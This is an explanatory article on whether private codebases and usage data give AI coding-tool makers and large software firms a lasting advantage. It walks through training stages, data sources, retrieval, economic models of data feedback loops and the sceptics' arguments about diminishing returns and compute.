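# Do private code and usage data give lasting advantages in AI coding tools?

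## Where coding models get their training data

AI coding tools use a language model to write, edit or explain source code. The simplest tools complete the line a programmer is typing. The most elaborate, called coding agents, plan a change, edit several files, run commands and correct their own errors with little human input. GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code are among the best-known tools.

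AI coding models get much of their ability from training on code that people wrote, a great deal of which anyone can download. Some companies also have enormous private codebases or detailed records of how programmers work, and can train models on them. People disagree about whether this data gives those companies a lasting advantage, and whether it could concentrate the ability to build software in a few firms. Much of the disagreement is about which data a model needs and at which stage of training.

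### The stages of training

A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text as tokens (short pieces, often parts of words) and predicts the next token. Training adjusts the parameters to improve these predictions.

Coding models are first pretrained on a huge mix of public text and public source code, and this stage uses the most data. The passages are short, typically 4,000 to 8,000 tokens according to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026). That is long enough for many individual files, but not for a project in which one file depends on code defined far away in another.

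Mid-training adds new data late in the main training run, before the final tuning. The term has no standard definition, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) gives a working one. It describes an intermediate phase that mixes some general data with more specialised data than pretraining uses, in a dataset smaller than the pretraining set but larger than the final tuning set. Few developers publish what goes into it, but Singhal and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA did. About 41% of their mixture was pull requests, which are proposed changes that other people review before the changes join a project. They collected 12.1 million of these from public projects on GitHub, the code-hosting site, along with any linked bug reports and review discussions. Whole repositories (a project's files and their history) made up 20%. Another 20% was pretraining data,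 repeated to keep the model from losing what it could already do. Agent traces, step-by-step recordings of coding agents at work, made up 10%. The rest was edit histories, build logs and other long documents.

After training on 500 billion tokens of this mixture and then the same fine-tuning, the smaller of NVIDIA's two models went from 60.7% to 64.5% on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real bug reports. Most of the gain came from the agent traces, which were mostly machine-made and made up a tenth of the mixture, rather than from the millions of pull requests. When Singhal and colleagues left the traces out of an earlier, shorter run, the gain on that test shrank from 3.8 points to less than one. They kept the human-made data because it helped with other skills, such as tracking a file through a long series of edits.

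Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower body of data, commonly requests paired with good responses. The amount of data varies widely. NVIDIA's full fine-tuning stage used 100 billion tokens. *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Google team used a few hundred examples to fix a particular fault in an editing tool. The tool kept making unrelated changes and deleting half-finished code, which the team blamed on training data made up of finished, reviewed work. Volunteers who had rejected a suggestion could record the edit they had wanted instead, and the team cleaned up these recordings by hand and trained on them.

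In reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. According to *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a common method is to reward solutions that pass unit tests, small programs that check whether other code behaves correctly. This stage requires tasks and a way to score them, usually inside a simulated task environment, an artificial workspace where an agent can practise.

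Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the later stages of training. Cursor, which makes a code editor, started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download and adapt. It continued pretraining on a mixture of mostly code, then ran reinforcement learning in environments that imitate real Cursor sessions and provide the same tools. The agent made several attempts at each task. Cursor scored them on correctness, brevity and good engineering practice, and penalized behavior such as writing a to-do list and not finishing it. Cursor never trained on the same task twice, so a long run needs many tasks. A company with years of recorded bugs and fixes could use those records to create them.

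### Four kinds of data

Public code is code that anyone can read. The Linux kernel is an example.

Stored private code is source code that its owner does not publish. Google's main repository holds billions of lines. Kini, Chandra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* that it relies on internal libraries and specialised languages that are absent from public training sets. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025) reports that 81.5% of contributions that year were made in private repositories, even though 63% of repositories were public. This figure doesn't show how much a model could gain from private code, much of which is probably routine and similar to public code.

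The history around code consists of reviews, bug reports, build failures and the sequence of edits. For example, it includes reviewers' comments and the edits made in response. Google Research's *Resolving code review comments with ML* reports millions of reviewer comments a year inside Google. Some of this history is public, including NVIDIA's 12.1 million pull requests. But a company that keeps its code private normally keeps the history private too, and "private code" in the broad sense covers both.

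Usage data, also called telemetry, records what programmers do with a coding tool. If someone accepts a suggested function and then rewrites half of it, the suggestion, the acceptance and the rewrite are all usage data. The data GitHub says it may collect from Copilot users includes their prompts, the code around the cursor, file names, the suggestions they accept or modify, and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The most familiar statistic based on usage data is the acceptance rate, the share of AI suggestions that programmers accept. Defining it takes some judgement. For example, Tabachnyk and colleagues count a code completion as rejected only if it stayed on screen for at least 750 milliseconds.

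### One bug fix and the records it leaves

Cursor describes a bug from its own engineering work. A program was supposed to retry a failed operation up to three times. The second and third attempts succeeded, but the program reported that all three had failed. A build tool, which converts source code into the form that runs, caused the bug. It had converted one variable in a way that carried the error from an earlier attempt into later ones.

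Suppose the same bug turned up at an insurance company that keeps its code on GitHub and buys its coding tool from a different firm. The repair described below is invented, but each step is ordinary.

| Step | Record | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The program fails in use | Error message and the log lines around it | The employer, perhaps through a logging service |
| A colleague reports the bug | A short description pointing to the code | The employer, or the code host if the bug tracker is there |
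| A programmer asks the coding tool for a fix | The prompt, the files the agent opened, its searches and commands | The tool maker |
| The programmer rejects one suggestion and alters the next | The rejection, the acceptance and the alteration | The tool maker |
| The build fails, then succeeds | Two build logs and the edits made between them | The employer, or the code host if it runs the builds |
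| A reviewer objects and the programmer revises | The comment, with the code before and after | The code host, on the employer's behalf |
| The team merges the change | The final code, linked to the bug report | The code host, on the employer's behalf |

Nearly every row can become a training example. *Large sequence models for software development activities* (Maniatis and Tarlow, 2023) describes the general form Google used, in which each example combines a state (the code as it stands), an intent (such as a compiler error or a reviewer's comment) and an action (the edit that dealt with it). For example, Google's editor logs a programmer's session as a series of snapshots. If the build fails at snapshot 2 and succeeds at snapshot 5, the edits in between are the repair. Kini and colleagues report extracting millions of examples this way without labelling them by hand.

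At the insurance company, the records are split between the tool maker and GitHub. The tool maker knows which suggestion the programmer rejected, but may never find out whether the accepted one passed review. That result is on GitHub, which has no record of the rejected suggestion. Calculating a measure like the code survival rate, the share of accepted AI-written code still present at some later point such as final submission, therefore requires joining the tool maker's records to the code host's.

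Google runs its own internal editor, review system and repository, and Maniatis and Tarlow say it has logged the interactions among them for decades. *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) lists fine-grained edits, build outcomes, pasted code and corrections to it, reviews and final submissions among the records, and says Google also tunes models on accepted, rejected and corrected suggestions. GitHub is in a partly similar position because it hosts code and makes Copilot.

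A company that holds data may not have permission to train on it. GitHub, for example, trains on data from individual Copilot plans unless the user opts out, but not on data from business and enterprise plans (*Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*, 2026).

Agents are changing where these records accumulate. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 40% of GitHub pull requests in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, counting only agents that GitHub could detect. An agent looking for a bug leaves a text record of every file it opens and every command it runs, and the tool maker will often have a copy. Much of a person's search goes unrecorded because it happens in their head or in a terminal that nobody logs. It's less clear how much a model can gain from a record of another model's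 habits, though NVIDIA's result with agent traces suggests it can gain something.

### Retrieval

Private code can also improve a tool's answers without any training, through retrieval, which means finding relevant files or documents when someone asks a question and adding them to the model's input. GitHub described one common method in a 2024 guide. Software converts each piece of a repository into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings, and stores the embeddings in a database. It then converts the programmer's question in the same way, finds the closest matches, and adds that code to the prompt. Agents can also search more directly. Cursor's Composer 2 can search the codebase by text or by meaning and open the files it finds.

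For the insurance company's bug, an agent might retrieve the retry loop, the error logs and the file that specifies the build tool's version. Retrieving them doesn't change the model's parameters. Training does, so it affects every later answer without the agent having to look anything up. But training takes computing power, and what the model learns becomes outdated as the code changes. An agent can retrieve a function that somebody merged this morning, even if the model was trained last month.

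Retrieval can miss the file that matters, and the model's maximum input size limits how much retrieved code it can use. Google's code completion feature accepts only 8,000 tokens, to keep it fast and limit costs, so Tabachnyk and colleagues rank the candidate snippets, putting recent edits before textual matches, and include as many as fit.

Retrieval lets a firm use a rented model with its own repository without training anything. This matters to the dispute over data because the firm's competitors can rent the same model and use it with their repositories.

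### What would count as a lasting advantage

A company has a data advantage if its tool performs better because the company holds data its competitors lack. This cause is hard to establish, since a tool may instead be ahead because of a stronger starting model, more computing power or a better-designed editor. On Cursor's own benchmark, which draws on its engineers' real sessions, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2, which is built on it, scored 61.3. That gain combines the effects of data, training method and computing power. Measuring the data advantage alone would require comparing the tool with an otherwise identical one that lacked the exclusive data.

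To last, the advantage must hold against new general models, meaning models that have not trained on the private code of the company using them. These improve quickly: in the same comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 56.5 and its successor GPT-5.4 scored 63.9, slightly above Composer 2, without Cursor's specialised training. An owner of private data can repeat its training on each new base model, so an old adapted model falling behind is weak evidence that the advantage has ended. A lasting advantage requires each round of training to improve on the new base model by enough to justify the cost.

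The lead also ends if competitors close the performance gap with substitute data, which need not be identical to the leader's. They may buy or license similar records, collect them from their own users, or generate artificial tasks.

Market concentration, the degree to which a few firms account for most sales or use, can refer here to the companies that make coding tools or to the companies that use them to build software. Usage data is most directly relevant to concentration among toolmakers, because the companies with users collect it. Large private codebases matter more for concentration among the companies that build software with these tools.

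A lasting advantage for some toolmakers doesn't imply one for some of the firms that use their tools, or vice versa. A single toolmaker could win the entire market and sell the same product to everyone, so that a ten-person firm would use the same tool as a bank. Or dozens of toolmakers could compete fiercely while only firms with decades of stored code benefited much from their products. Google has a stake in both markets because it sells coding tools and uses them to build its own software.

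## The case for a lasting advantage from private code and usage data

The argument for a lasting advantage links five claims. Private code differs from public code, and models do better on the kind of material they have trained on. Using a coding tool produces further data that outsiders can't see. Improvements made with this data attract more users, who produce more data, in a cycle called a data feedback loop. Companies that hold the data early therefore stay ahead.

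### How private code differs

Jane Street, a trading firm, is an extreme case. It writes everything from trading systems to accounting software in OCaml, a language that few other companies use much. *Large Scale Trading System*, a case study on OCaml's website, puts the firm's codebase at over 30 million lines, of which nearly a million are open source. Jane Street's John Crepezzi suspects that the firm has more OCaml code than exists everywhere else, according to AI Engineer, which hosted a 2025 conference where he spoke. The firm also has its own build and code-review systems, so some commands there would be unfamiliar even to a model that writes OCaml well.

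Besides internal libraries and languages, the unfamiliar material at Google includes internal systems for storage, scheduling and data processing, where other companies would use open-source ones, according to Kini and colleagues. Private projects can also be much bigger than open-source ones. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tests AI code reviewers, partly on tasks from two company repositories. These average more than 100,000 source files, compared with an average of about 3,000 for the open-source projects it uses.

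These differences matter only if they make models worse. Ahmed, Bird and colleagues tested this in *Studying LLM Performance on Closed- and Open-source Data* (2024), using code that Microsoft had never released. They took 10,000 samples each of open-source and Microsoft code in C# and C++, picked a random token in each sample, and asked an OpenAI model to predict it from the code before it. In C++, accuracy fell from 71.9% on open-source code to 64.4% on Microsoft's. In C#, it was almost the same, at 71.3% and 71.6%. The C++ drop was largest for identifiers, the names programmers give to functions and variables, where accuracy fell from 59.0% to 46.2%, compared with a drop of about six points on all other tokens.

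The models in that experiment are long out of date, so the size of the gap is little evidence about current ones. The difference between the languages is harder to dismiss, because even within one company, only some of the private code was unfamiliar to the model.

### What models gain from familiar material

Benchmark designers already treat a model's familiarity with a repository as something to control for. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends comparing a model's score on a public test with its score on unreleased tasks of similar difficulty. The possible causes it lists for a gap include familiarity with the repositories and with how their bug reports are written, but also having seen the answers, so a gap alone doesn't prove that familiarity helps. But if knowing a public project does help a model fix that project's bugs, training on a bank's private repository ought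 to help it fix the bank's bugs.

Some companies have acted on this belief. Meta fine-tuned a model for Hack, a programming language used mainly inside Meta, and its paper on the results helped persuade Jane Street to try the same with OCaml. Gulati's *Talk: AI Engineering at Jane Street* (2025) recounts that showing a model the firm's code was not enough. Jane Street needed many examples that resembled the tasks it wanted done, so it began collecting them by taking snapshots of programmers' workspaces. Google reports that its adapted model beat the standard Gemini in a trial with 29,000 developers.

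Jane Street's experience strengthens the argument in one way, because few companies have kept good records of the steps that lead to finished code.

### Data from use

Toolmakers make a similar claim about their users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor trains on real users' responses as well as in simulated environments because "it's much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it." When GitHub announced that it would train on individual users' interactions, its chief product officer, Mario Rodriguez, wrote that "the future of AI-assisted development depends on real-world interaction data". He cited higher acceptance rates after GitHub trained on data from Microsoft employees, but gave no figures.

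The most explicit version comes from the Chinese technology company Tencent. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, describe how they turn the use of a code-completion tool, CodeBuddy, into training data:

1. The tool proposes code to fill a gap at the programmer's cursor.
2. The programmer accepts, changes or ignores the proposal and carries on typing.
3. Software tracks the code on either side of the gap. When the programmer moves elsewhere, it records whatever now fills the gap.
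4. A second language model trims this to the length of a useful suggestion, and automated checks discard faulty examples.
5. The team trains the completion model to produce the final version straight away.

Over five months, while the team also refined the filtering, the acceptance rate among Tencent's own developers rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among external users, the rate was 25.0% for the old model and 37.6% for the new one. The external result is stronger evidence for the feedback loop because it suggests that corrections by one group of programmers improved the tool for others working on different code.

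Dong and colleagues expect general models to converge in ability and competition to shift to unusual requirements and business logic that never appear on the internet. They write that learning from such material "becomes the primary barrier to entry for competitors". Their figures give this mixed support. CodeBuddy's 10,000 daily users each sent about 273 requests a day, and the main training set had 50,000 examples, equal to under 2% of one day's requests. Not every request yields a usable example, but a much smaller competitor could plausibly collect 50,000.

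A lasting lead therefore requires large gains from much larger datasets. When the team increased the number of Python examples from 30,000 to 200,000, performance kept improving, apart from some outliers. They measured performance by how closely the output matched the text programmers had written, not by whether programmers accepted it.

### From better tools to more users

There is less direct evidence that better tools attract more users. Dong and colleagues state that a tool that handles project-specific logic better will attract more users, but they measured acceptance among existing users, not new sign-ups. *AI and the Economy* (2026) describes the same loop for AI products in general and concludes that it can produce "winner-take-most" markets. It also describes an opposing effect, in which cheap AI tools give small firms abilities that only large ones used to have, and leaves open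 which effect is stronger.

Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data Layered Power*, uses Google's search monopoly as a case study to argue that market power lies more in control over how future data arises than in the datasets a company has already accumulated. Applied to coding tools, this means a competitor might license an old archive of code and reviews but still have no access to the corrections programmers will make to the leader's suggestions next week.

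### Hagiu and Wright's model

Even if every step of the argument so far is right, an early lead in data doesn't necessarily last. The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright worked out when such a lead does last in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (2020). The *RAND Journal of Economics* published a later version in 2023.

In their basic model, an incumbent and an entrant compete for the same customers over successive periods. Each firm's product has a standalone value, which is what it would be worth without any customer data. Learning adds to this value by an amount that grows with the number of periods the firm has served the market, usually up to a ceiling. Firms can sell below cost to win customers and their data. All customers are alike, so the firm with the better offer wins all of them. The model thus assumes a winner-take-all market and shows which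 firm wins, so it can't be evidence that the market for coding tools will concentrate.

The value of the incumbent's head start is

D = (1 − δ) × [(a₀ − b₀) + δ(a₁ − b₁) + δ²(a₂ − b₂) + …]

Here aₜ is what learning would add to the incumbent's product t periods from now if the incumbent won every period, and bₜ is the same for the entrant if the entrant won every period. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight firms give to next period's money relative to this period's. The entrant wins if its standalone value exceeds the incumbent's by at least D. Whichever firm wins the first period also wins all later ones, because each win adds to what it has learned.

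The formula compares two possible futures, so today's gap in data is only one part of it. The incumbent's advantage grows with how much it has already learned, how steep its learning curve is and how high its ceiling is, and shrinks as the same three measures rise for the entrant. An improvement that adds equally to both products doesn't change the advantage, which helps the case for a lasting lead. A better general model that every toolmaker can rent would leave the leader as far ahead as before, unless the new model already included what the leader had learned from its users.

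### A two-firm example

The numbers in this example are assumed. Two toolmakers sell to the same programmers. Each year of serving the market makes a tool worth $4 more a month to each programmer. The incumbent has served the market for three years, so learning has added $12 a month to its tool's value for each programmer. The entrant has no data. The annual discount factor is 0.9.

| Assumption about learning | Extra standalone value the entrant needs |
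|---|---|
| Stops after 3 years for both firms | $2.24 |
| Stops after 10 years for both firms | $7.33 |
| Never stops | $12.00 |
| Stops after 3 years, but the entrant gains $5 a year | None; it can win with a tool worth about $0.20 less |

In the first row the incumbent's $12 head start is worth only $2.24, because the entrant would catch up in three years and can sell at a loss until then. Suppose the entrant's standalone product is $3 better. On the first day its tool is still worth $9 less overall, so it has to charge $9 below cost while the incumbent sells at cost. The entrant charges $5 below cost in the second year and $1 below in the third, then earns $3 a month per programmer from the fourth year on. In the model, firms can always finance such losses. A real start-up might not be able to, which would favour the incumbent.

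With a ten-year learning curve, the same $12 head start is worth more than three times as much. If the gains level off early, a large stock of data gives little protection, so the Tencent team's argument depends heavily on the claim that performance was still improving at 200,000 examples.

Hagiu and Wright's *Is knowledge power?* gives a reason why gains from more data might continue for a long time. A driver-assistance system may reach 90% accuracy with a moderate amount of data and need far more to reach 99.99%, yet most of the value lies in those last rare cases. The same argument could apply to a coding agent that changes a payment system without supervision, but it is weaker for an autocomplete tool whose mistakes a programmer can delete in a second.

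The article also lists three conditions outside the formula: the data must not go out of date quickly, competitors must lack good substitutes for it, and they must be unable to copy the resulting improvements by looking at the product. Hagiu and Wright don't think these conditions usually hold. In an article quoted in Boston University's *When Data Can Give You a Competitive Edge*, Hagiu writes that many executives' belief in an unbeatable edge from customer data is "usually wrong".

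### Learning across users and within one customer

The example assumed across-user learning, in which data from each customer improves the product for all of them, as every driver's journey improves traffic predictions in Google Maps. Within-user learning improves the product only for the customer who supplied the data, as when a smart thermostat learns one household's habits. A coding tool can do both. It might use millions of rejected suggestions to learn that programmers dislike unrelated edits, and one bank's corrections to learn how that bank names its database tables.

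A head start is worth the same for both kinds of learning, but Hagiu and Wright show that the winner earns less from within-user learning. Customers can foresee that a tool will become harder to leave as it learns about them, so they demand a lower price at the start. With across-user learning, they have no such reason to bargain, because one customer's choice barely affects what the tool learns.

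When a tool learns both from each customer's own use and from everyone else's, customers can get stuck with it. A customer who leaves alone loses the benefit of what the tool has learned about them and what it will keep learning from others. If each customer expects the others to stay, the incumbent can keep the market with a somewhat worse product than a rival's, even if both products are free and anyone can switch.

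### Toolmakers and large software firms

A toolmaker's case for a lasting advantage depends mainly on across-user learning. The toolmaker pools data from many customers to improve one product, then uses the better product to win more customers. Some customers don't allow training on their data, so the pool doesn't include every customer's data.

Toolmakers can add within-user learning by adapting a model to each client, which Jackson and colleagues say Cursor is exploring. In *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, Hagiu (2024) gives customised language models as an example of "compounding switching costs". The model improves as a company's employees use it, and what it learns doesn't carry over to a competing product. This would help a toolmaker keep existing clients but not win new ones.

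A large software firm can train a model on its own codebase to help write its own software, as Google can with its code. Competitors need a model that works with their build rules rather than Google's. A start-up that builds on popular open-source libraries can already rent a model whose training data included many examples of them. Google's code puts it ahead of other software companies only if training on that code helps Google more than general tools help everyone else.

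Kini and colleagues assembled a dataset of about a trillion tokens that went well beyond source code. It included edits that made services run faster, traces of how programs behaved in production, and timelines of the searches and documents that programmers used. Such records might teach a model how to maintain a very large system over many years, and few public projects offer examples of this work. Much of the cost of training is also fixed, so a firm with tens of thousands of programmers can spread it over far more work than a firm with fifty.

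The feedback loop is less direct for Google, because a better internal tool doesn't bring it new programmers the way a better editor brings Cursor new customers. The tool may help existing staff produce more changes and reviews, which go into the next round of training. But Google's lead over other software companies would keep growing only if it also turned faster coding into better products and more sales.

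### The factual premises

The argument depends on the following factual premises. The first five apply to toolmakers and large software firms alike.

1. Current general models still do worse on private code, or on the tasks that private records describe, than they would after training on that data.
2. Training adds enough beyond what retrieval can supply to justify its cost, and does so again with each new general model.
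3. Gains continue at the volumes of data that the leading companies already hold.
4. The data stays useful long enough for a lead to build up.
5. Competitors can't buy, collect or generate good substitutes, or copy the improvements without the data.
6. For toolmakers, enough customers permit training on their data, and programmers or their employers choose tools for the qualities that this data improves.
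7. For large software firms, training on their own code and records raises their output by more than generally available tools raise the output of their competitors.

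## The case against a lasting data advantage

Sceptics make two arguments. The first is that a data advantage exists but fades, because each further batch of data adds less, code goes out of date and general models improve. The second is that computing power, research skill and the best general models are the scarce inputs, so private data adds little to the lead of whoever has them. If the first argument is right, a latecomer can catch up, but if the second is right, a latecomer without those inputs stays behind however much data it collects.

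### Diminishing returns

In *The Empty Promise of Data Moats*, published on the website of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Casado and Lauten (2019) gave an early version of the argument that data advantages fade. Investors call lasting protection against competitors a moat. Casado and Lauten distinguish data from true network effects, such as a telephone becoming more useful as its owner can call more people. More data only improves the product, and the improvements get more expensive, because useful new examples become harder to find and overlap more with what the company already has.

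Their example is a customer-support chatbot. Customers constantly ask simple questions, such as where a package is, but they ask many others only once. In the study they cite, the collected questions covered at most about 40% of what customers wanted, and more data beyond that point brought no advantage. Current language models handle unfamiliar wording far better, so the 40% figure shouldn't be applied to coding tools. The argument about cost holds up better. The leader pays more and more for each rare case, while its competitors are still collecting the common ones cheaply.

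A learning curve puts numbers on this. Suppose a tool's error rate follows

error = a × n^(−b)

where n is the number of training examples, a is a constant and b sets how fast error falls as data grows. Take b = 0.1, which is an assumption for illustration and not a measurement of any coding tool. Ten times the data then multiplies the error by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79, which is a cut of about 21%. Another tenfold increase cuts 21% of what is left. Halving the error takes 1,024 times the data.

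If a smaller firm's tool has an error rate of 10%, a competitor with ten times the data has a rate of 7.9%, a lead of 2.1 percentage points. A new general model that removed nine-tenths of both firms' errors would cut that lead to 0.2 points, without either firm losing any data. The lead shrinks because both error rates fall by the same proportion, whereas in Hagiu and Wright's model a shared improvement adds the same amount to both products and leaves the lead unchanged.

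Some errors may remain however much data a firm has, for example because a request is ambiguous or the examples contain mistakes. With such an error floor, the formula becomes error = floor + a × n^(−b), and extra data reduces only the part above the floor.

| Smaller firm's error | Error floor | Error with ten times the data | Lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 7.9% | 2.1 |
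| 10% | 6% | 9.2% | 0.8 |
| 1% | None | 0.79% | 0.21 |
| 1% | 0.6% | 0.92% | 0.08 |

The assumed b is at least plausible. Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, used published results on image recognition to estimate exponents between 0.033 and 0.143, which means that ten times the data cuts error by 7% to 28%. They saw no levelling off in the larger of the two studies they used, which went up to 300 million images. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) also had not reached an error floor in real applications, though it found one in toy problems.

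In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 117 small models on public code and tested them on an internal codebase of production software. They measured loss, which is higher when a model gives a low probability to the token that comes next, so their results don't convert directly into error rates. One formula they fitted has a data exponent of 0.298, much steeper than 0.1, but also a loss floor of 0.219. According to that formula, increasing the training data of their largest model from 12.8 to 128 billion tokens halves the part of the loss that comes from limited data but lowers total loss by only about 12%. A second formula fitted somewhat better and implied no floor.

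Luo and colleagues found that extra public training data improved predictions of internal code, with no sign of saturation within the range they tested. Defenders of the data advantage can point to the lack of saturation, but because the extra data was public, general models can erode an owner's advantage without access to the owner's code.

The exponent also varies by programming language. In another paper titled *Scaling Laws for Code*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on seven languages and found that Python benefited most from more data, while Rust levelled off sooner. A large archive might therefore keep improving a model for longer at a company that mainly writes Python.

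### Ageing code and improving general models

*Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (Gurov, 2026) followed lines of code through the histories of 120 public TypeScript projects. Programmers deleted half of the lines within 3.0 years of writing them, and deleted, moved or rewrote half within 1.3 years. The shorter figure is more relevant to a model that has memorised exact names and calls, because its suggestions can break when a colleague renames a function. For broader habits, such as how a company handles failed payments, both figures probably overstate how quickly the data loses value, since deleted code can still be a good example.

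Old code can also mislead a model. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov et al., 2026) tested models on 29 versions of three popular Python libraries. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 points lower on functions that had changed between versions than on stable ones. Some errors were calls that would have been correct for a different version. A model trained on twenty years of a bank's code might mix up the bank's old and current systems in the same way. However, the gap was smaller for newer models. Ageing is also a weaker objection to usage data than to stored code, because a steady supply of new records suffers less from it.

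The datasets used to train general models have grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) argues that the benefit of pretraining on specialist text shrinks as general models improve, though it doesn't vanish. That paper is about political science, where much of the specialist vocabulary also appears in public text. The name of a bank's internal payments library may never appear in public text, so training on the bank's private code could keep some of its advantage.

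*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) gives defenders a different reply: companies may be using their data too late. Models pretrained on a mix containing between 1% and 5% specialist data, then fine-tuned on the same data, beat models that were only fine-tuned on it, at every amount of pretraining data tested. Disappointing results from fine-tuning might therefore understate how much private code can improve a model. But a company can only use this method if it can afford to pretrain a competitive model or persuade a model developer to include its data.

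### Computing power and research skill

Few companies can afford to develop a leading model. Hardware accounts for roughly half to two-thirds of the cost, and research staff for a quarter to half, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). It projects that single training runs will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. However, an input's share of the cost may not reflect how much it matters. A company has already paid for its private code, so the code would add little to a training budget even if it made a large difference.

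*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides more direct evidence by relating the benchmark scores of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, to training compute (the amount of computation used in training), release date and developer. For the best models, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. The top model's training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between the first and last periods studied. If exclusive data put developers ahead, the developer's identity would probably explain more of the performance.

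This evidence weakens the case for data less than it seems to. Mertens and colleagues calculate compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens, so doubling the training data also doubles the measured compute. Data quality falls partly under the developer effects, which are large among smaller models, where some developers get the same performance as others with up to 61 times less compute. The benchmark, MMLU-Pro, tests broad knowledge and reasoning rather than programming. Developer effects played a somewhat larger role on a mathematics benchmark, and coding might resemble mathematics in this respect.

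Computing power can also partly replace human data. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the company's models got consistently better at coding when given more computing power, both during reinforcement learning and while working on each problem. Reinforcement learning lets a developer with enough computing power turn a limited set of tasks into a great deal of training material. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, describe synthetic data in general as a way to substitute computing power for training data.

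Korinek and Vipra add that skilled researchers prefer employers with plenty of computing power and like to work alongside other skilled researchers, so talent and computing power tend to collect in the same companies. As an example of what money can do, they cite xAI, which had a model in the top three of a widely used ranking within 17 months of its founding. They think computing power will remain a bottleneck, but they also call proprietary datasets very useful to model developers and expect companies in many industries to gain from fine-tuning on their own records.

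*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a feedback loop that requires no user data. Computing power makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and the customers' payments fund more computing power. From outside, this looks much like a data feedback loop, because in both cases the leader has the most users and its product keeps improving. A growing lead is therefore poor evidence for either explanation. Computing power also limits sales directly. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* notes that Anthropic can't sell more model use than it has the capacity to run.

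Returns to computing power diminish too. In Mertens and colleagues' estimates, a tenfold increase would raise a score of 50% to about 69%, but a score of 90% only to about 95%. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that because extra computing power yields smaller gains, any remaining competitive advantage lies in fine-tuning data and records from serving particular customers rather than in computing power. But its account of flattening performance relies on models from before 2025, and reinforcement learning has since given developers another productive use for computing power.

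### Data that many firms can use at once

Jones and Tonetti observe that data is nonrival, meaning that any number of firms can use it at once without using it up. Every maker of coding tools in the world could train on the same million bug fixes. Much of this dispute instead assumes that a dataset belongs to one company and helps only that company. Data is also excludable, meaning that its owner can keep it secret, so a data advantage depends on the owner continuing to withhold the data.

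In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms have a reason to withhold data. Selling it brings in money but makes it more likely that a competitor will displace the seller. In their main numerical example, each firm uses 13% of other firms' data, although 56% would be best for society. If consumers own the data and can sell it to many firms, the share rises to 49%. Jones and Tonetti chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not to describe any real industry.

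A bank doesn't sell coding tools, so it could license its code reviews to several toolmakers without creating a competitor for itself, although it might worry about leaking secrets or helping other banks. A leading toolmaker would give up part of its lead by selling its usage data. Whether a data advantage lasts could therefore depend on who controls the records of programmers' sessions. If employers could take those records to any toolmaker, the current leader's collection would protect its lead much less.

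### Rare cases and small differences in quality

Defenders of a lasting data advantage can accept the learning curve and still argue that the last few errors matter. Casado and Lauten concede that rare cases can favour whoever gets to them first, because they are hard to collect. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives an example from FORM, a specialised scientific language that is absent from general training data. A model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 4,633 verified examples, beat a general model with 756 billion parameters by more than 20 percentage points. The comparison included only open-weight models, so the best proprietary ones might have done better. The result also suggests that a few thousand of the right examples may be enough, in which case having some access to rare material matters more than having the most data.

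A small difference in quality can also determine which product people buy. Casado and Lauten give the example of a cancer screen that is 85% accurate, which would get far more use than one that is 80% accurate and would then collect more data. With coding agents, even smaller differences can add up over a long task. Suppose a task has 50 steps, every step must succeed, and errors are independent. An agent with a 1% error rate per step completes about 60% of such tasks. Under the assumed learning curve, an agent with ten times the data has an error rate of 0.79% and completes about 67%, so a lead of about 0.2 percentage points per step becomes a lead of nearly 7 points per task. This gap would be smaller if the agents caught and fixed some of their own mistakes, as current ones often do.

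For autocomplete, where each suggestion stands alone, buyers may never notice a small difference in error rates. A company would have to try each tool on about 33,000 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 1% and 0.79% at the usual 5% significance threshold. Detecting the difference between 10% and 7.9% would take about 3,000 tasks per tool.

### Where the predictions differ

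| Evidence to look for | If the data advantage lasts | If it fades | If computing power and general models matter more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating private training on each new general model | Adds a similar amount each time | Adds less each time | Adds less than switching to a better general model |
| Toolmakers with the same general model but unequal usage data | The one with more data stays ahead | The gap closes | The gap is small from the start |
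| Newcomers that succeed | Those with exclusive data | Those with smaller but recent datasets | Those that train or can rent a top model |

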